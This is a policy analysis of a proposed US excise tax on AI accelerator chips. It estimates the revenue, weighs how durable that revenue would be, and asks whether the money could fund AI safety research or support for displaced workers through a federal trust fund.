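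The staff who estimate the budget effects of bills for Congress subtract roughly a quarter from the revenue any new excise would collect. They assume that the tax does not change the size of the economy, so each dollar of excise leaves a dollar less in wages and profits that the government would have taxed. For example, if Nvidia absorbs $3,000 of tax on a chip, its taxable profit falls by $3,000 and its corporate tax by up to $630. Subtracting a quarter may be too much for a chip excise, since part of the burden could fall on suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea that pay little American tax.

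| Billions of dollars a year | 5 percent tax | 10 percent tax | 25 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on current sales | 12.0 | 24.0 | 60.0 |
| Lost to lower purchases or prices | −0.6 | −2.2 | −12.0 |
| Tax collected | 11.4 | 21.8 | 48.0 |
| Lost income and payroll tax | −2.9 | −5.5 | −12.0 |
| Gain to the budget | 8.6 | 16.4 | 36.0 |

If sellers passed the full tax on to buyers, a 25 percent tax would collect $54 billion with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and $38 billion with an elasticity of 2. Revenue would be lower in the first year because some buyers would purchase chips before the tax took effect.

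Import records suggest that the $240 billion estimate of the tax base may be a little high. Hsiao counted $143.2 billion of imported processing units in the first half of 2026, or $286 billion a year. A 25 percent tax on all of it would raise about $72 billion before any response from buyers, but that total includes machines unrelated to AI and the other parts of AI servers. If accelerators made up 60 percent of the value, as in the example of the $50,000 server, the base would be $172 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue has since risen by about a fifth in a single quarter, and the same growth in imports would bring the base to around $210 billion. The import figure misses accelerators that enter the country under other customs codes.

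A chip excise would raise much more than ending full expensing for AI data centers, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson for the Tax Foundation, estimates that his bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion if a smaller economy reduces other tax receipts. A 10 percent excise would add more than $29.9 billion to the budget in two years. Warner's bill would mainly make companies pay the same tax sooner, so its revenue would fall from $6.9 billion in 2027 to below zero by 2034.

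The Tax Foundation's estimate may be too low. Its low, central and high scenarios assume the bill would cover different numbers of data centers, but all three imply the same starting total of about $144 billion of data center equipment in 2027. That is half the annual rate at which the United States was importing processing units in early 2026.

### Would the revenue last?

The revenue from a one-time tax on new chips depends on companies continuing to buy them, and a few companies make most of the purchases. The largest cloud companies supplied $60.1 billion, or 56 percent, of Nvidia's data center revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If they halved their orders, Nvidia's data center revenue would fall by 28 percent.

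Estimates of spending differ even for the current year. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff put the largest cloud companies' data center spending at roughly $700 billion in 2026, while a Goldman Sachs estimate that Lautz and colleagues cite puts the capital spending of a few such companies at $581 billion. A ten-year estimate of the tax's revenue will be at least as uncertain.

Nvidia's growth may be slowing. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January, up from $115.8 billion in the previous quarter, but the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Adjusted to 13 weeks, the forecast is about $121 billion, which would be growth of 4 percent, down from 20 percent the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, and this forecast assumes no sales of AI chips to China. Broadcom's forecast, by contrast, implied quarterly growth of 30 percent.

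Worldwide semiconductor sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom ended. A similar fall in accelerator sales would reduce annual revenue from a 10 percent excise to about $15 billion, from $22 billion. The government would probably also be losing income tax from technology companies and their shareholders at the same time.

A slower decline could reduce revenue more. Suppose companies bought only enough chips to replace computing power as it wore out after five years. If TPP per dollar kept growing 45 percent a year, computing power that costs $240 billion today would cost about $37 billion to replace in five years. A 10 percent tax would collect $3.4 billion.

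So far, buyers have responded to cheaper computing by spending more in total, but this may not continue. In slides from February 2026, Jones shows that the share of American income going to computers stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent for decades, even as computers spread everywhere, because their prices fell fast. If AI chips followed the same pattern, revenue from a percentage tax would eventually grow no faster than the economy.

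Buyers could also shift to chips that bear less tax. If cloud companies replaced $40 billion of merchant chips with custom chips that cost a quarter as much, the tax base would shrink by $30 billion and a 10 percent tax would collect about $2.7 billion less. If companies put new data centers in other countries, the chips in them would not be taxed.

Revenue from Senator Wyden's proposed tax on data center receipts would fall less in a slump than revenue from a chip excise tax, because operators would owe it every year they had customers, including on receipts from chips bought years before.

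### Compared with income and payroll taxes

In fiscal 2025 the federal government collected about $2.7 trillion in individual income tax and $1.7 trillion in payroll tax, which together made up 84 percent of its revenue. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* gives the same share and argues that this dependence is dangerous if AI replaces many workers. A 25 percent chip excise would add $36 billion to the budget, or 0.8 percent of what those two taxes raised. If AI reduced income and payroll tax receipts by 1 percent, the government would lose $44 billion.

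A chip excise could not replace taxes on work, then, even at a high rate. Michel goes further and argues that taxes on AI capital cannot raise significant revenue at all. He claims that even a 100 percent tax on $1.4 trillion of AI spending, an optimistic projection for a single year, would be inadequate. But that amount is more than a quarter of federal revenue. His stronger argument is that a heavy tax would shrink the base.

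Lautz and colleagues argue that existing taxes on corporate income, capital gains and property will probably capture much of the unusually high profit from AI. Nvidia's accounts partly support this. Its operating income in the October quarter was $77.5 billion, and the 21 percent corporate tax on that would be about $16 billion, before deductions and lower rates on some foreign sales. A 10 percent chip excise would take a year to add that much to the budget.

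### Jones's case for $100 billion a year on AI safety

In his February slides, Jones wrote that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, about $100 billion a year, on AI safety. He again asked whether a GPU tax should pay for it, but did not answer the question or propose a rate.

He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would be about 5 percent of GDP a year.

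But a large risk does not justify spending unless the spending reduces it. The paper behind the slides, by Jones, expresses this as

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, about 180 for the average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so the best share is slightly under 1.8 percent of GDP.

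Jones's full model gives much higher figures because it assumes that spending works better. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population would nearly double the spending.

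Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For instance, if spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, the best level would be zero.

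*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Growiec and Prettner, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that even if the risk is about 1 percent, at the bottom of the range of expert estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove it. That calculation assumes the money would eliminate the risk entirely, so it gives an upper limit on spending but does not estimate what the spending would achieve.

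Although $100 billion is therefore modest by the standards of these models, it would require a very high chip tax. If buyers' total spending stays at $240 billion, the rate has to be 71 percent to collect $100 billion, and 125 percent to add $100 billion to the budget after the loss of other taxes. With full pass-through, a rate of about 51 percent would collect $100 billion if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, but no rate would be enough if it were 2, because revenue would peak at $60 billion. Jones also told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that at least 1 percent of GDP would be optimal. That is more than $310 billion a year, which exceeds American buyers' current spending on accelerators.

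Jones's argument for the spending also does not depend on where the money comes from. If safety research is worth $100 billion a year, the government could pay for it with income tax or borrowing. A chip tax has the extra appeal of charging AI developers for a risk they impose on others, but a 125 percent tax would have large effects on every other user of chips.

### Could safety research use the money?

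Spending on safety research is tiny compared with these sums. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, put current spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified. That is about $90 million a year if the comparison was with 1 percent of GDP, and it probably excludes much of what AI companies spend internally. Based on that figure, even a 1 percent chip excise, which would add about $1.8 billion to the budget, could pay for a twentyfold increase.

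The main constraint would be the number of researchers. At $1 million per researcher, including computing, $100 billion would pay for 100,000 of them. The safety field probably has a few thousand today, and training more takes years. Some of the money would go to people already doing the work, or to projects relabeled as safety research to attract funding.

A safety program funded by the tax could run into trouble if chip sales fell, as medical research did when a rapid expansion in its funding ended. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health from about $14 billion to $27 billion between 1998 and 2003, and universities hired and built on the assumption that growth would continue. When it stopped, many more scientists were competing for grants, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from about 30 percent to 20 percent within three years.

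Computing could absorb more money than salaries. If the whole $100 billion went to building data centers for safety research, and accelerators were 30 percent of the cost, the program would buy $30 billion of chips, an eighth of what American buyers purchase in a year. During a shortage, those chips would have to come from other users. The program would also owe the excise on its chips unless Congress exempted it.

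Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies whether safety research should take computing from customers or from research into stronger models. The lab in his model starts with the same 5 percent safety share as in his earlier scenario. Customers give up about two months' worth of AI services, and the lab moves that computing into safety research, most heavily at the start. This cuts the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario built on judgments about risk. They suggest that large amounts of safety computing could be useful, and more useful early on, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer.

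A government could get that result without a tax by requiring labs to reserve computing power for safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a safety program, and Yoshua Bengio and other researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan notes that it is hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. An agency giving out grants would face the same problem, though it could at least require researchers to publish their results.

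A reasonable safety research program might begin with a few billion dollars a year and grow if the results were good. A chip tax of 1 or 2 percent would fund that, so safety research is a weak reason for a high rate, at least at first.

### Support for displaced workers

Politicians have proposed several ways to make AI companies pay for support to workers. None relies on a chip excise.

| Proposal | Source of money | Use |
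|---|---|---|
| Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Worker programs and higher unemployment benefits |
| Senator Wyden's white paper | Receipts of data center operators, and fewer tax breaks for new data centers | Undecided, with priority for people whom AI harms |
| Dario Amodei's essay | Taxes on "relevant companies," or a higher capital gains tax | Basic income if demand for labor falls permanently |

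Senator Mark Kelly first described his fund in September 2025, when he wanted leading AI companies to contribute to it, according to *Kelly Releases AI for America*. That plan would have paid for energy infrastructure and support for workers. The bill he introduced a year later replaced the contributions with taxes, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026). Its tax on advertising gives the fund money that does not depend on AI investment.

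Wyden's staff asked for comments on how to use the revenue from his tax. The amount the tax would raise is unknown because the white paper gives the rate only as a low single-digit percentage. Lautz and colleagues object that a small tax on receipts can be a large tax on profit. A 4 percent tax on receipts equals 40 percent of profit for a company that earns 10 cents on each dollar of sales, and 200 percent for one that earns 2 cents.

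Amodei's company, Anthropic, published its own proposals in June 2026. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes the proposals, which set out government responses to unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Unemployment was 4.3 percent at the time. The proposals include basic income and public ownership of shares only at the "unprecedented" level. The token tax bill that Osmonbekov reported on is also meant for a period of mass unemployment.

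A chip excise would pay for modest help in a mild downturn. If unemployment rose by one percentage point, about 1.7 million more people would be unemployed, and the $16.4 billion from a 10 percent excise would provide about $9,600 for each of them. If unemployment rose from 4.3 to 10 percent, the $36 billion from a 25 percent excise would provide about $3,700 for each additional unemployed person. The excise would not raise enough for a basic income, since $36 billion divided among roughly 270 million American adults is $133 a year each.

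If AI causes unemployment, the tax might raise money when unemployed workers need it, because companies that are replacing workers with AI will probably be buying chips. But if unemployment rose because an AI boom had ended, chip sales and tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help.

### How a federal trust fund works

Congress often puts the revenue from an excise into a trust fund, an account on the government's books. Companies pay the tax to the Treasury, and the Treasury credits the fund with the same amount. If the fund receives more than it spends, the Treasury gives it government bonds and uses the cash for other purposes. When the fund later needs money, it redeems the bonds, and the Treasury raises the cash through taxes or borrowing.

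Unlike the trustee of a private trust, Congress can change the fund's purpose, cut the tax that finances it or spend its money on something else. In 1993, for example, Congress raised the gasoline tax by 4.3 cents a gallon to reduce the deficit, and did not direct that money to the highway fund until 1997.

The law that creates a fund must also say who can spend the money. Some funds can pay out automatically, while others need Congress to approve an amount each year. A fund that needs this approval can build up a large balance that its program is not allowed to use.

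Putting the revenue from a chip excise into a trust fund would make the tax appear to raise more than it does. Under a 10 percent tax, the fund would receive the full $21.8 billion, but the general budget would lose $5.5 billion in income and payroll taxes. If the fund spent everything it received, the deficit would rise by $5.5 billion.

### Does earmarked money add to spending?

Congress can offset the revenue from an earmarked tax by giving the program less from the general budget. It did so with Superfund, the program that cleans up polluted land. The Superfund taxes returned in 2022, and the program gained the right to spend the receipts without waiting for annual approval. For fiscal 2024, Congress cut the program's regular appropriation by more than half, from about $1.28 billion to $540 million, so much of the tax revenue replaced money the program was already getting.

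State governments have sometimes used federal highway grants, which come from the gasoline tax, to replace their own highway spending. The economist Brian Knight found in 2002 that states cut their own spending by almost a dollar for each extra dollar of grants. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2004 that they cut it by about 50 cents. But a study of the highway grants in the 2009 stimulus law found that states spent more of their own money. The effect seems to depend on the rules attached to the grants and on what states would have spent without them.

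If the tax funded AI safety, the government could not offset much of the new money by cutting existing spending, because it spends so little on safety now. AI companies, however, might reduce their own safety research if public money paid for the same work. Federal and state governments could much more easily offset a fund for workers by cutting what they already spend on unemployment benefits and job training.

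### When the tax falls short

Congress has handled shortfalls in its trust funds in different ways.

A fixed charge per chip could lose value over time, as the federal gasoline tax has. That tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993. Inflation has removed more than half of its value, and cars use less fuel. Congress has neither raised the tax nor cut highway spending to match. Since 2008 it has moved about $275 billion into the highway fund, nearly all of it from the general budget. In 2014 the fund came so close to running out that the government prepared to delay payments to states.

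Superfund received less protection. After its taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, the program used up its remaining tax money by about 2003, and general revenue then covered most of the cost. Inflation-adjusted annual funding fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, and the program finished fewer cleanups. Drivers and construction companies in every state notice when highway money stops, but fewer people notice a slower cleanup. AI safety research would probably have as little political protection as Superfund.

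The black lung fund is the closest warning for a program that supports workers. It pays benefits to coal miners disabled by lung disease when no mining company can be made to pay, and is financed by a tax on each ton of coal. Coal production fell by more than half between 2008 and 2024, and Congress let the tax rate fall by about half for 2019. Because the law entitles miners to the benefits and lets the fund borrow from the Treasury, the payments continued and the fund's debt grew to more than $4 billion.

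A fund for displaced workers could similarly owe benefits for years after chip sales fell. Congress could reduce that risk by spending less than the tax raises in good years. Suppose a 10 percent excise brought in $21.8 billion a year for three years and the fund spent $12 billion a year. The fund would save about $29 billion, enough to keep spending at that rate for about six more years if revenue then fell by two thirds. But a large balance would tempt Congress to spend it on something else, and the government would have to borrow or raise other taxes when the fund drew down its balance.
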